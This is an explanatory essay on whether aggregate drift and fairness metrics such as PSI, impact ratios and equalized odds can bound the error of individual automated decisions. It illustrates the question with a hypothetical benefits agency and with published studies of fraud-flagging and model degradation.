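# Do aggregate drift and fairness metrics bound per-decision error in deployed AI systems?

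## What do drift metrics, fairness metrics and per-decision error measure?

Automated decision systems award benefits, price loans, shortlist job applicants and pick tax returns for audit. In most of them, a model turns the record of a case into a score, and a rule turns the score into a yes or a no. The organisations that run these systems monitor aggregate metrics and seldom review decisions one by one. An aggregate metric is a single number computed over a batch of decisions, such as one month's cases. Drift metrics measure how much the incoming data have changed since a reference period, fairness metrics compare how the system treats different groups of people, and an average error rate is the share of decisions that were wrong.

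Aggregate drift and fairness metrics can bound average error, but only under assumptions about the data, and they do not bound the probability that a given decision is wrong. In a given month, a system can show little drift, treat groups similarly and make few errors overall, while some people still face a high chance of a wrong decision. Per-decision error is hard to bound partly because "error" can mean several things in a single case.

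### One claim and three kinds of error

Take a hypothetical benefits agency that makes 100,000 automated decisions a month, of which 2% are wrong. That is 2,000 wrong decisions a month.

In March a woman who works irregular shifts applies for housing support. She enters her rent, savings, household size and recent income, and the agency adds her address history from its own files. These recorded facts are her features, written x. The model gives her a score of 0.91, its estimate of the probability that she is eligible. The agency approves every claim that scores above 0.80, so it approves hers. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) writes this step as a decision that is 1 if a score R is greater than a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. In September an auditor finds that the approval was wrong, because she had a second job, which the form didn't ask about,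 and her income was over the limit.

The six-month gap is typical. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, treat such a gap as part of what makes a decision prediction-based. The decision depends on a fact that nobody knows yet, such as whether a borrower will repay a bank loan.

The *realised error* of a decision is 1 if the decision is wrong and 0 if it is correct. Her decision was wrong, so its realised error is 1, but nobody at the agency could have known that in March.

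The *conditional error risk*, r(x), is the probability that the decision is wrong for cases with recorded features x. As Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) explain in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, people with the same features may differ in other ways, but the procedure has no record of those differences and must treat these people alike. Suppose 1,000 claimants have exactly this woman's record and 900 of them are eligible. The agency approves all 1,000, so r(x) is 10%. If it had refused them all, r(x) would have been 90%. Her second job doesn't affect r(x) because it is not in x. If the agency started collecting payroll data, her x would change and so would her r(x), so the risk depends on what the agency records as well as on how it decides. In a real file with dozens of fields, hardly any two claimants match, so r(x) is easier to reason about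 than to measure by counting cases. The average of r(x) over the agency's cases is the expected error rate, here 2%.

*Harm-weighted error* weights each mistake by the harm it does. The usual tool is a loss function, which assigns a penalty to each combination of decision and true outcome. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) defines a classifier's expected risk as this loss averaged over all cases. Suppose wrongly refusing an eligible family has a loss of 20 and wrongly paying an ineligible one has a loss of 1. A refusal with a 2% risk of error then has an expected loss of 0.4, four times the expected loss of an approval with a 10% risk of error.

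Setting those costs takes judgement, and the person affected may see them differently from the agency. Wilms and Heitz describe a table of benefits to that person, with one entry for each combination of decision and outcome. Their example is a medical treatment that helps patients who have the disease but harms those who do not, through severe side effects. They point out that the usual fairness metrics implicitly assume that a positive decision is worth the same to both. The woman with the second job received a positive decision, but it will leave her with a debt if the agency reclaims the money.

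To *certify* a decision is to prove that it is right, or to give an upper limit on its error risk that holds for that particular decision (for instance, that r(x) is at most 1%). An official can prove an entitlement decision right by recomputing the entitlement from verified payslips and the text of the law. The statement that 98% of March decisions were right does not certify any one of them. Certificates can also become outdated. *Available Guardrails* (2026), a study of systems that answer only some of the cases they receive, warns that a certificate can look valid after the data have shifted.

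### Drift metrics

Two kinds of data shift matter here. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes them by splitting the joint distribution of inputs x and outcomes y into p(x), how common each kind of case is, and p(y|x), how likely each outcome is for such a case. Under *covariate shift*, p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. Under *concept shift*, p(y|x) changes while p(x) stays the same. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives lending examples of both, with a general rise in wages as covariate shift and a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy as concept shift. For the benefits agency, a wave of claims from students would be covariate shift. A new law that raised the income limit on 1 April would be concept shift, because some records that meant "not eligible" in March would mean "eligible" in April.

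The distinction between covariate shift and concept shift is less clear in practice. If the reference data contain no students, there is no old relation between a student's record and eligibility to compare with the new one. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the existing measure of concept shift is ill-defined in such cases and proposes a replacement.

Most drift metrics on a dashboard compare inputs only. The commonest in credit scoring is the *population stability index*, or PSI. An analyst divides a variable into bins and records the share of cases in each bin during the reference period (q) and now (p). The index adds up one term per bin:

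PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here is the calculation for the incomes that claimants declared to the agency.

| Declared monthly income | Reference share, q | March share, p | (p − q) × ln(p / q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 40% | 30% | 0.029 |
| 1,000 to 1,499 | 30% | 30% | 0.000 |
| 1,500 to 1,999 | 20% | 25% | 0.011 |
| 2,000 and over | 10% | 15% | 0.020 |
| **PSI** | | | **0.060** |

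By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures*, trace these cut-offs to a rule of thumb by Lewis. The agency's 0.060 would count as no substantial change, although the lowest band has shrunk by a quarter, or 10,000 claims in a month of 100,000. *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper cut-off at 0.2 instead. It also identifies the PSI with the symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard quantity in information theory.

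du Pisanie and colleagues list some awkward properties of the index. The values that chance alone would produce fall as the sample grows and rise with the number of bins, and fixed cut-offs ignore both. If a bin is empty in one period and occupied in the other, the PSI is infinite. Nor can the index tell a change in the population from a change in how someone measures it. Their illustration is a variable that counts recent credit enquiries. A new lender enters the market and checks everybody for marketing purposes, every customer's count goes up by one, and nobody has become a worse risk.

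The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance* is the largest gap between a variable's cumulative shares in the reference period and now. The cumulative share at a given value is the proportion of cases at or below it. In the income table, 40% of claimants used to fall in the lowest band and 30% do now. The gap is no larger at any higher band, so the distance is 0.10. The calculation needs categories with a natural order, so it works for income bands but not for application channels (branch, phone, online).

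Analysts often convert this distance into a significance test, which with large batches can flag even very small changes. du Pisanie and colleagues compare a reference sample of 100,000 people, split evenly between men and women, with a second sample of the same size that is 50.5% male. The test rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15%, although the PSI is only about 0.0001.

A third kind of metric, the *percentage of features flagged as drifted*, summarises many variables at once. Monitoring software from Evidently AI tests each column separately. When the reference set has 1,000 rows or fewer, the default for numerical columns is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, with a p-value of 0.05 or less counting as drift. For larger sets, the defaults are distance measures with a threshold of 0.1. The software then reports the share of columns that drifted and, by default, declares drift for the dataset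 once that share reaches 50%. If the agency's model uses 20 features, nine of them can drift without the software declaring dataset drift. The default tests also do not detect a rise in the number of blank entries, so Evidently AI recommends a separate check for those.

Testing each column separately can also miss covariate shift, which *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) defines in terms of the joint distribution of all the inputs. For example, the shares of large households and low rents might both hold steady while large households move into low-rent homes.

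### Fairness metrics

Fairness metrics are calculated from a table of decisions by group. Suppose the agency's March figures look like this, with the last three rows filled in later from audits and appeals.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| Approved | 48,000 | 26,000 |
| Eligible | 48,000 | 26,000 |
| Eligible but refused | 600 | 400 |
| Approved but not eligible | 600 | 400 |

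*Demographic parity* requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups. The agency approved 80% of claims from group A and 65% from group B, so the demographic parity gap is 15 percentage points.

The *impact ratio* divides the same two rates instead of subtracting them, giving 65 / 80 = 0.81. The usual pass mark is 0.8, known as the "four-fifths rule" in American employment law. In its guidelines on hiring tests, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024) generally regards a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller difference can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers. The agency in the example passes narrowly, since another 400 refusals in group B would lower the ratio to exactly 0.8.

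*Limitations of Four Fifths Rule* (Raghavan and Kim, 2026) examines computer scientists' use of the four-fifths rule to measure whether an algorithm complies with discrimination law. The four-fifths rule's official standing is now in doubt. According to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026), the EEOC submitted a rule for White House review on 16 October 2026 that would withdraw the interpretive parts of the guidelines, though they stay in force until the new rule takes effect. Independently of the guidelines, the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023) requires employers who use automated hiring tools to publish impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity from an audit no more than a year old. The auditor may leave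 out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, which could exclude nearly 2,000 people in a batch of 100,000.

*Equalized odds*, the criterion that Hardt and colleagues proposed, takes into account whether each person is actually eligible. It requires groups to have equal true positive rates (the share of eligible people whom the agency approves) and equal false positive rates (the share of ineligible people whom it approves). The true positive rates are close, at 98.8% for group A and 98.5% for group B, but the false positive rates are 5.0% for group A and 2.9% for group B. Although each group has an overall error rate of exactly 2%, an ineligible claimant in group A is 1.75 times as likely to get the money as one in group B. Some dashboards combine the two comparisons. One of the ten fairness measures in IBM's *Evaluation metrics*, the manual page for a commercial monitoring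 product, averages the absolute gaps in the two rates, which would give 1.2 percentage points here.

A model's scores are *calibrated* if they match how often claims turn out to be eligible, so about 90% of the claims scored at 0.9 are eligible. Kleinberg and colleagues define *calibration within groups* as the same condition applied to each group separately. Calibration constrains only the average over claims with the same score. If half the claims scored at 0.9 come from people whose records imply a 99% chance of eligibility, and the other half from people whose records imply an 81% chance, the score is still calibrated because the average is 90%.

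Hardt and colleagues call a criterion *oblivious* if it depends only on the joint distribution of group, outcome and decision (or score). All the fairness metrics above are oblivious. With two groups and yes-or-no decisions, an analyst can compute the first three from eight counts, without seeing any claimant's file.

### Which metrics need the true outcomes

| Metric | Data required | When the agency can compute it for March |
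|---|---|---|
| PSI, Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, share of features flagged | Inputs | End of March |
| Demographic parity gap, impact ratio | Decisions and groups | End of March |
| Equalized odds | Decisions, groups and outcomes | After audits and appeals |
| Calibration within groups | Scores, groups and outcomes | After audits and appeals |
| Average error rate | Decisions and outcomes | After audits and appeals |

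In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a lender who expects 5% of 100 new customers to default within a year has to wait the full year to check that prediction. Banks monitor population stability in the meantime because they can measure it. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, describes the same practice across the field. Operators use drift as a proxy for performance because true outcomes are often unavailable while a system is running. Evidently AI likewise calls drift in features and predictions "proxy metrics".

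Outcome data also tend to be more complete for some decisions than for others. The agency will learn of many wrongful approvals through routine audits of the people it pays, but it learns of a wrongful refusal mainly when the claimant appeals, and some claimants never do. Even the 2% error rate is therefore an estimate unless someone has also checked a random sample of the refusals.

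## How much does an average error rate say about one decision?

Suppose the agency knows that r(x) averages exactly 2% over all its cases. No real agency knows this, but we can't learn anything from an estimate of the average that we couldn't learn from the exact value.

### How many cases can carry a high risk

An average of 2% does rule some things out. Write ε for the average and pick a level of risk t, say 50%. Let s be the share of cases whose risk is t or higher. Those cases contribute at least s × t to the average, and the other cases can't pull it back down, because a probability is never negative. So s × t is at most ε, which gives

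s ≤ ε / t

This is Markov's inequality, a standard result in probability theory. With ε at 2%, the limits for the agency are:

| Risk of error, t | Largest possible share of cases at t or above | Claims in a month of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 100,000 |
| 10% | 20% | 20,000 |
| 50% | 4% | 4,000 |
| 100% | 2% | 2,000 |

If an agency decides 100,000 claims a month with an average error rate of 2%, at most 4,000 claimants can face a risk of error of 50% or more. This limit holds for any model and any group of claimants. But the agency can't tell from the average which claimants these are, or whether there are any. One agency might have a 2% risk on every claim, while another has a 50% risk on 4,000 claims and no risk on the other 96,000. Both average 2%, and both will find about 2,000 errors a month, give or take a hundred. For a single claimant, the average alone is consistent with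 any risk from 0% to 100%.

More information about the spread of risk would tighten the limit. Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control*, work with prediction sets, which give a range of possible answers instead of one, but their algebra applies equally to yes-or-no decisions. They treat the error risk as a function of x and bound the average of its k-th power. With k = 1, this is the ordinary average, which gives the limit above. With k = 2, the limit becomes (r/t)², where r is the root-mean-square risk. If the agency knew that its root-mean-square risk was 5%, then at most (5/50)², or 1%, of its claims could carry a risk of 50% or more, which would lower the limit from 4,000 claims to 1,000.

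The agency has almost no way to learn that number. The average of r(x)² is the chance that two independent claimants with the same record both get a wrong decision. This happens to 0.04% of such pairs at the agency where everybody has a 2% risk and to 1% at the agency with the coin tosses, so anyone with enough matched pairs could distinguish the two agencies. But a real file contains hardly any such pairs. Lee and Ren point out that, for data in general, it is hard to learn anything beyond the average from one outcome for each x, though repeated outcomes for the same x can help.

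### How badly a group can fare

The arithmetic for groups is just as short. If a group makes up a share δ of all cases and has an error rate e, its errors alone amount to δ × e of all cases. That can't be more than ε, so

e ≤ ε / δ

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) proves this for prediction intervals. It gives the example of a doctor whose forecasts hold for 95% of patients overall. They could still fail for every patient under 25, if they hold often enough for older patients to keep the average at 95%. At the agency, the error rate can reach 20% in a group that makes up a tenth of all claims, and 50% in a group that makes up 4%. In a group that makes up 2% or less, it can reach 100%, because the 2,000 errors are enough to cover every claim in the group.

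An organisation could try to protect groups by lowering its average error rate, but the average would have to be very low. To guarantee an error rate of at most 2% in every group that makes up a tenth of claims, the agency would need an average of 0.2%, or 200 errors a month. To guarantee the same for every group that makes up 1% of claims, it could make at most 20 errors a month.

The 2,000 people who received wrong decisions are a group with an error rate of 100%, but they can be identified only in hindsight. The limit is more interesting for groups that the agency could have recognised from claimants' records, such as people with irregular hours who moved house twice in a year. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, show that the worst such group of a given size consists of the cases with the highest risk of error. An analyst can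 see how wrong the model was in each past case but not the underlying risk, so Li and colleagues train a second model to predict the risk from the recorded features and correct for some of that model's own error.

### Why it matters which decision someone gets

Every claimant knows she belongs to the group of people who got the same decision she did, and that group's error rate can differ from the average. In March the agency refused 26,000 claims, 1,000 of them wrongly, and approved 74,000, also 1,000 of them wrongly. The average error rate was 2%, but 3.8% of the refusals and 1.4% of the approvals were wrong.

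The gap is much wider when one of the two answers is rare. Suppose the agency also screens its 100,000 claims for fraud, and 1% are fraudulent. The screening tool flags 95% of the fraudulent claims (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of the honest ones (its specificity).

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total | Share of these decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 4,950 | 5,900 | 83.9% |
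| Cleared | 50 | 94,050 | 94,100 | 0.05% |
| All claims | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 | 5.0% |

The tool classifies 95% of claims correctly, but only 16% of its flags are right. A tool that flagged no claims would be 99% accurate. Flagged claims make up 5.9% of the total, so the group limit for them, the highest error rate that a 5% average permits, is 5 / 5.9, or 85%. Their actual error rate is 84%, and it can be this high without any bias or malfunction.

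Real fraud can be far rarer than 1%. In 2025 the US Social Security Administration began holding benefit claims made over the phone while it checked them for fraud. According to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (2025), the checks found that two of more than 110,000 claims had a high probability of fraud, and they slowed the processing of retirement claims by 25%. Government Executive (2025) adds that even those two were not certain to be fraudulent, and that the agency flagged less than 1% of claims as potentially fraudulent. If those two were the only fraudulent claims, the hypothetical tool above would have flagged about 5,500 honest claimants to catch them and still been 95% accurate.

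The share of flags that are correct can also change after launch. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses an algorithm to select housing benefit claims for review. Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reports that two out of three "high risk" cases in the pilot were receiving the wrong amount. The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reports that over three years of real use, two-thirds of flagged claims were legitimate and more than 200,000 people wrongly faced investigation.

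These figures don't establish why the share fell, but a change in the mix of claims alone could explain the drop. With the hypothetical tool, two-thirds of flags are right when 9.5% of claims are fraudulent, and one-third are right when 2.6% are. Its overall accuracy is 95% in both cases, so a manager who watched only that number would miss the drop.

### When an average does settle single cases

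If auditors check every decision in a batch correctly and find no errors, then every decision in that batch was right. Likewise, an error rate of 100% means that every decision was wrong. Such an audit covers only the decisions that the auditors checked, and an error rate of zero does not prove that the system will decide similar claims correctly next month. For example, a thousand independent decisions that each carry a 0.1% risk of error have a 37% chance of producing no errors.

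The audit also has to cover every decision. An agency that finds no errors in a random sample of 300 decisions can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence, an error rate of just under 1%, which would mean nearly 1,000 wrong decisions a month. Estimating error rates this low requires specialized methods.

The average also applies to each claimant if every case carries the same risk, so that r(x) is 2% for everyone. This would be credible if errors were unrelated to the content of a claim, for instance if a transmission fault reversed 2% of all decisions at random.

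A model is unlikely to have the same 2% risk of error on every claim, and the agency's scores contradict that assumption. The agency approves claims that score above 0.80. If the scores are calibrated, approvals are wrong 1% of the time at a score of 0.99 and 19% of the time at 0.81, and refusals at 0.79 are wrong 79% of the time. For every claim to have a 2% risk, every approved claim would have to score exactly 0.98 and every refused claim exactly 0.02. The woman with irregular shifts scored 0.91, and approvals at that score would be wrong 9% of the time.

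By Markov's inequality, an average error rate of 2% allows at most about 2,530 people a month to be in the position of the claimant at 0.79. The agency's March audit found 1,000 wrongful refusals. At a 79% error rate, about 1,270 refusals would produce that many, so at most roughly 1,270 people could have been in that position in March. Splitting errors by type therefore gives a tighter limit than the overall rate, but the agency would need the scores themselves to identify these people.

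Li and colleagues studied the best available model for predicting a patient's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, from genetic, demographic and clinical facts. When they broke down its errors by age and race together, performance varied sharply between the combined groups, in a way that separate breakdowns by age and by race did not show. Someone who checked only one attribute at a time could have concluded that risk was more even than it was.

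The risk of error can differ even among people who get the same decision from the same tool. DWP uses another model to flag requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit, and staff then review each flagged request. *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports the department's own fairness analysis. The model was more likely to flag claimants aged 35 and over, but reviewers were less likely to find those flags correct, so a flag was weaker evidence against an older claimant than against a younger one. The model was also more likely to flag non-UK nationals, but reviewers rejected their flagged requests about as often as those of UK nationals. The reviewers may have made mistakes too, so these rates measure agreement with staff, not proven fraud.

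Trendall also says staff rejected about 7,000 flagged requests over three years, or less than 0.2% of applications a year. The department describes the model as three times better at identifying fraud risk. If that means its flags are right three times as often as random picks, most of the flags could still be wrong. If 1% of requests were fraudulent, for example, 97% of the flags would be wrong.

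### What the percentage counts

The errors discussed so far have all been in whole decisions. Many dashboard percentages count something else, and two 2026 studies measured how much difference this makes.

In *RISED*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) propose a set of tests for medical AI before it goes into use. One test makes small changes to patients' records that should not matter, such as adding random noise like the slight differences between laboratories' measurements, and counts how many yes-or-no decisions flip. They tried it on a synthetic data set with 2,000 test patients. The model looked excellent by the usual summary measure, with an AUROC of 0.961. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome scores higher than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

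They then compared the order of the patients' scores before and after each change. The rank correlation, which is 1 if the order stays the same, was above 0.95 for every change and averaged 0.981. Yet noise at the 10% level flipped 10.1% of the decisions, about 200 patients. The mildest change, a small rescaling of age, flipped 2.5%.

Both results can be true because a rank correlation summarises movement across the whole list, while a decision depends on whether a patient is above or below the cut-off. If the cut-off is at 600th place out of 2,000, moving a patient from 610th to 590th changes her decision but hardly affects the correlation. Bellibatlu and colleagues attribute the changed decisions to patients near the cut-off.

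If a patient's true outcome is fixed and the model's yes-or-no answer flips between the original and noisy versions of her record, one of the two answers is wrong. The error rates on the original and noisy records must therefore add up to at least 10.1%, so at least one of them is above 5%.

The result depends on the data and the model. Decisions were steadier on real health data, where five of six data sets passed the test with average flip rates between 0.04% and 3.6%. The sixth had only 61 test patients, too few for a verdict. On the synthetic data, Bellibatlu and colleagues also compared three types of model with nearly equal AUROC, from 0.955 to 0.963. Their average flip rates ranged from 1.9% to 6.4%, and the steadiest model had the lowest AUROC. A low flip rate does not prove that a model is good. On the real data set with the fewest flips, from American hospitals, the AUROC was only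 0.636. The flip rate also depends on which changes the tester tries, and it is an average over those changes, not a worst case.

Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, tested language models that act as judges of other models' work. They had one rank ten candidates, repeated 100 such requests at least a day later with every byte the same, and compared the answers. How stable the judge looked depended on what they counted:

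| What has to stay the same | Unchanged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The whole ranking | 78 of 100 | 78% |
| The top candidate | 95 of 100 | 95% |
| The order of each pair of candidates | 4,436 of 4,500 | 98.6% |

Ten candidates form 45 pairs. If two neighbours swap places, 44 of the 45 pairs keep their order, but the ranking changes. Of the 22 rankings that changed, 11 differed by exactly one such swap. The changes were spread over 16 of the 25 tasks, so they did not all come from one odd request.

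Zhu and Zhang had decided in advance to require 99% agreement on whole rankings, and the judge failed that test. If they had chosen the measure afterwards, they could have reported the same answers as almost perfectly stable. Other set-ups may do better, because many of their candidates were nearly tied, which makes swaps likely, and they used shared commercial services. They recommend choosing the measure beforehand to match the conclusion it has to support, so someone who needs only the winner would measure how often the winner stays the same.

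The benefits agency also has to choose whether to count errors by decision or by claimant. If it decided every claimant's case afresh each month and got 2% wrong each time, between 2% and 24% of claimants would get at least one wrong decision in a year. The share would be 2% if the errors affected the same people every month, and 24% if they never affected anyone twice.

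## Does a low drift score mean that few decisions are wrong?

The agency can have a drift score for March on the last day of the month, long before it knows the error rate. A low score doesn't establish that the model is still about as accurate as before, though it is tempting to read it that way.

A low PSI limits how much average error can have risen, provided that the error rate inside each bin has stayed the same. But the limit is loose, and the agency can't check that condition from inputs alone. The limit also applies only to the change in error, so if the system was wrong 30% of the time in the reference period, a PSI of zero is at best evidence that it is still wrong 30% of the time.

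### The most that PSI can prove

Average error is each bin's share of cases times its error rate, summed over all bins. If the shares move from qᵢ to pᵢ while the error rates eᵢ stay fixed, the average changes by Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × eᵢ. The average rises most when every decision is wrong in the bins that grew and right in the bins that shrank. It then rises by the total share of cases that the growing bins gained, which is called the *total variation distance*. For the agency's incomes in March, this distance is 10%, because the two upper bands gained five percentage points each.

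PSI limits this distance. Sudjianto and Burakov (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling*, expand the formula and show that it is the sum of two Kullback–Leibler divergences, one from the new shares to the old and one from the old to the new. The smaller of the two can be at most half the PSI. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that the total variation distance is at most the square root of half of either divergence. Together these give

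total variation distance ≤ √(PSI / 4) = ½ √PSI

Average error can rise by up to 15.8 percentage points when the PSI is 0.1, and by up to 25 points when it is 0.25.

Only a system that was already wrong in a large share of cases could come close to those figures. An operator who knows the old average, a, can get a tighter limit on the new one, b. As long as the error rates inside the bins stay fixed, the divergence between the old and new shares of right and wrong decisions can't exceed the divergence between the bins. Written out, this is

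(b − a) × ln[ b(1 − a) / (a(1 − b)) ] ≤ PSI

| PSI | Largest rise in average error for any system | Highest new average, starting from 2% | Highest new average, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 12.2 points | 6.7% | 11.6% |
| 0.10 | 15.8 points | 8.6% | 13.9% |
| 0.25 | 25.0 points | 14.0% | 20.6% |

A simple case comes very near the 13.9%. Suppose a system gets every decision wrong in one bin and every other decision right, and that bin grows from 5% of cases to 13.8%. The PSI is then 0.098, with 0.089 from that bin and 0.009 from the rest of the cases. By the usual rule of thumb this is not a substantial change, but average error has nearly tripled, from 5% to 13.8%. The agency, which starts from 2%, could go from 2,000 wrong decisions a month to almost 8,600 before its PSI reached 0.1.

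The bins give a tighter limit than the index. The top income band grew most in proportion, from 10% of claims to 15%. No band's share grew by more than half, so if error rates within the bands held steady, average error rose by at most half, from 2% to 3%. The PSI of 0.06 alone would have allowed 6.7%. In their review of stability tests, du Pisanie and colleagues describe a similar metric, the largest proportional change in any bin. Their examples use a cut-off of 0.2, which would cap the rise in average error at a fifth of its old value. However, small bins can trigger false alarms. In one simulation the metric flagged income, whose distribution had not changed, because a bin with about 3% of customers had grown by 0.7 points.

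A claimant can't learn anything about her own case from these limits, because covariate shift doesn't change r(x). The woman who works irregular shifts has a 10% risk of a wrong decision whether the month's PSI is 0 or 5.

### Error without drift, and drift without error

The cap does not hold under concept shift. If April's claims match March's in every recorded field, the PSI between the two months is zero for every variable, even though the law raises the income limit on 1 April. In March the agency correctly refused 25,000 claims. If 10,000 claims like these are valid in April and the model still refuses them, wrong decisions rise from 2,000 to 12,000. A change that reversed the right answer in every case would raise the error rate from 2% to 98% and leave the PSI at zero.

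This kind of shift is common in data like the agency's. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets, using more than 86,000 model configurations. They found that changes in the relationship between inputs and outcomes, or concept shift, were the most prevalent. Five datasets are too few to establish how common concept shift is in general, but the finding is evidence against treating it as a rare exception.

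Once outcomes are known, an analyst can separate the two causes. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) splits a loss of performance into a part due to changed inputs and a part due to a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. By then the agency would already know that its error rate had gone up. Before the outcomes arrive, the analyst can tell much less, and *Explanation Shift* (2023) cites theorems on the impossibility of predicting how far a model has degraded. Methods that estimate error without outcomes must make assumptions about the shift.

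The proviso can also fail without any concept shift, because records in the same bin can differ in other ways. People with irregular hours could go from 5% to 50% of the lowest income band while the band stays the same size. If the model makes more errors on their claims, the error rate in the band rises but the PSI for income does not change. Using a bin for every combination of features would avoid this, but 20 features with four bins each make about a trillion combinations, and the agency has only 100,000 claims a month.

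A data fault can also go undetected by a drift score. If a programming mistake attaches each claimant's income to the next claimant's file, nearly every record is wrong. But the list of incomes is the same as before, so the PSI is zero for income and for every other variable.

Large drift can also be harmless. If online claims grow from 10% to 90% of the total and paper claims fall from 90% to 10%, the PSI for application channel is 3.5, fourteen times the cut-off for a substantial change. If the model is wrong 2% of the time in both channels, average error stays at 2%. If it is more accurate on online claims, average error falls.

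### How variables, bins and sample size affect the score

Small shifts in several variables can add up even when none of them crosses a threshold. Du Pisanie and colleagues simulated a lender with 10,000 customers and shifted six of the ten variables in its scorecard by about five percentage points each, four towards higher risk and two towards lower. All six had a PSI below 0.03. The average predicted risk of default rose from 9.92% to 10.67%, or about 75 more expected defaults. This does not show that errors rose, since the scorecard's predictions for the new customers may be correct, but the population had become riskier while all six shifted variables looked stable. The only variable flagged was the total amount outstanding, which they had not shifted and whose PSI was infinite.

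Operators can also calculate the PSI of the model's own score, which combines all the variables, but it can stay low even when individual variables change a lot. *A Proposed Simulation Technique for Population Stability Testing in Credit Risk Scorecards* (du Pisanie, Allison and Visagie, 2022) describes an earlier simulation in which the share of existing customers fell from 80% to 57% and the number of recent credit enquiries rose sharply. The PSI for enquiries averaged 0.80, but the PSI of the score, calculated across ten buckets of predicted risk, was only 0.093, low enough to count as no substantial change.

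In the same simulation, the PSI for existing customers averaged 0.256, just above the upper cut-off of 0.25. Du Pisanie and colleagues drew 1,000 samples from the changed population, and the PSI fell below 0.25 in 27.5% of them. The population was the same every time, so the label depended on which applicants happened to be in the sample.

In small batches, chance can produce a high score with no drift at all. When the reference set is large, the average PSI from chance alone is roughly the number of bins minus one, divided by the batch size. With ten bins and 50 cases, that is 0.18. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data, drawing every day's batch from the reference data so that nothing had really changed. With an alarm threshold of 0.2, the average number of days with a false alarm was:

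| Cases per day | Days with a false PSI alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30 |
| 100 | 29 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 250 | 0.4 |

A detector that gives few false alarms can still miss real drift. Singh also tried maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a test that compares all the variables together. With default settings it gave very few false alarms, but it detected almost nothing when he raised people's ages by up to 20 years.

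The agency's monthly batches are large enough to make chance variation negligible, but they can hide an error confined to one office. If an office that handles 1% of claims starts recording incomes wrongly, at most 1% of the month's cases change bins. Moving that many from the lowest income band to the highest gives a PSI of about 0.001. Monitoring each office separately would reveal the change, but an office with 50 claims a day would constantly set off false alarms.

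The PSI also depends on how the analyst chooses the bins. With the four income bands in the agency's table, it is 0.060. Merging the two lower bands into one and the two upper bands into another reduces it to 0.044 for the same claims. Income changes within a band don't affect the score, so if everyone earning 1,450 a month dropped to 1,050, it would stay the same.

There is also no agreed meaning of "low". On Sudjianto and Burakov's scale, a value from 0.02 to 0.10 suggests moderate drift, and a higher value means the model should be recalibrated. The agency's 0.060 is moderate drift on that scale. Commercial software vendors often let customers decide what counts as low. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, includes PSI in its monitoring product and tells users to set their own alert thresholds, balancing sensitivity against false alarms.

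The percentage of features that have drifted discards still more information, because it doesn't show which features moved or how far. In the simulation with the PSI of 0.80, at most two of the ten variables had drifted, so a rule that requires half of them to drift would have raised no alarm. The percentage also counts every feature equally. If the agency's model relies mainly on declared income, a change in that one feature could affect most decisions but would add only five points to the percentage for a 20-feature model. And if the software uses significance tests at the 5% level, it will flag an average of one in 20 unchanged features in every batch.

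### How well drift alerts track real losses

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) presented what they called the first analysis of how models age. They trained four standard types of model on each of 32 datasets, which covered weather, flight delays, hospital waiting times and share prices. In thousands of simulated deployments, they trained a model on one year of data and tested it after a gap of varying length. Although they chose data without abrupt changes, performance deteriorated over time in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset.

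The study didn't test any particular drift alert, so the 91% is not a failure rate for alerts. In one comparison, a neural network predicted accurately for a year and then began to break down, while a linear model trained and tested on the same data stayed accurate. A score that depends only on the inputs would have been identical for both, so no threshold could have separated the model that failed from the one that didn't. Vela and colleagues conclude that data drift alone can't explain model failures or serve as the trigger for retraining.

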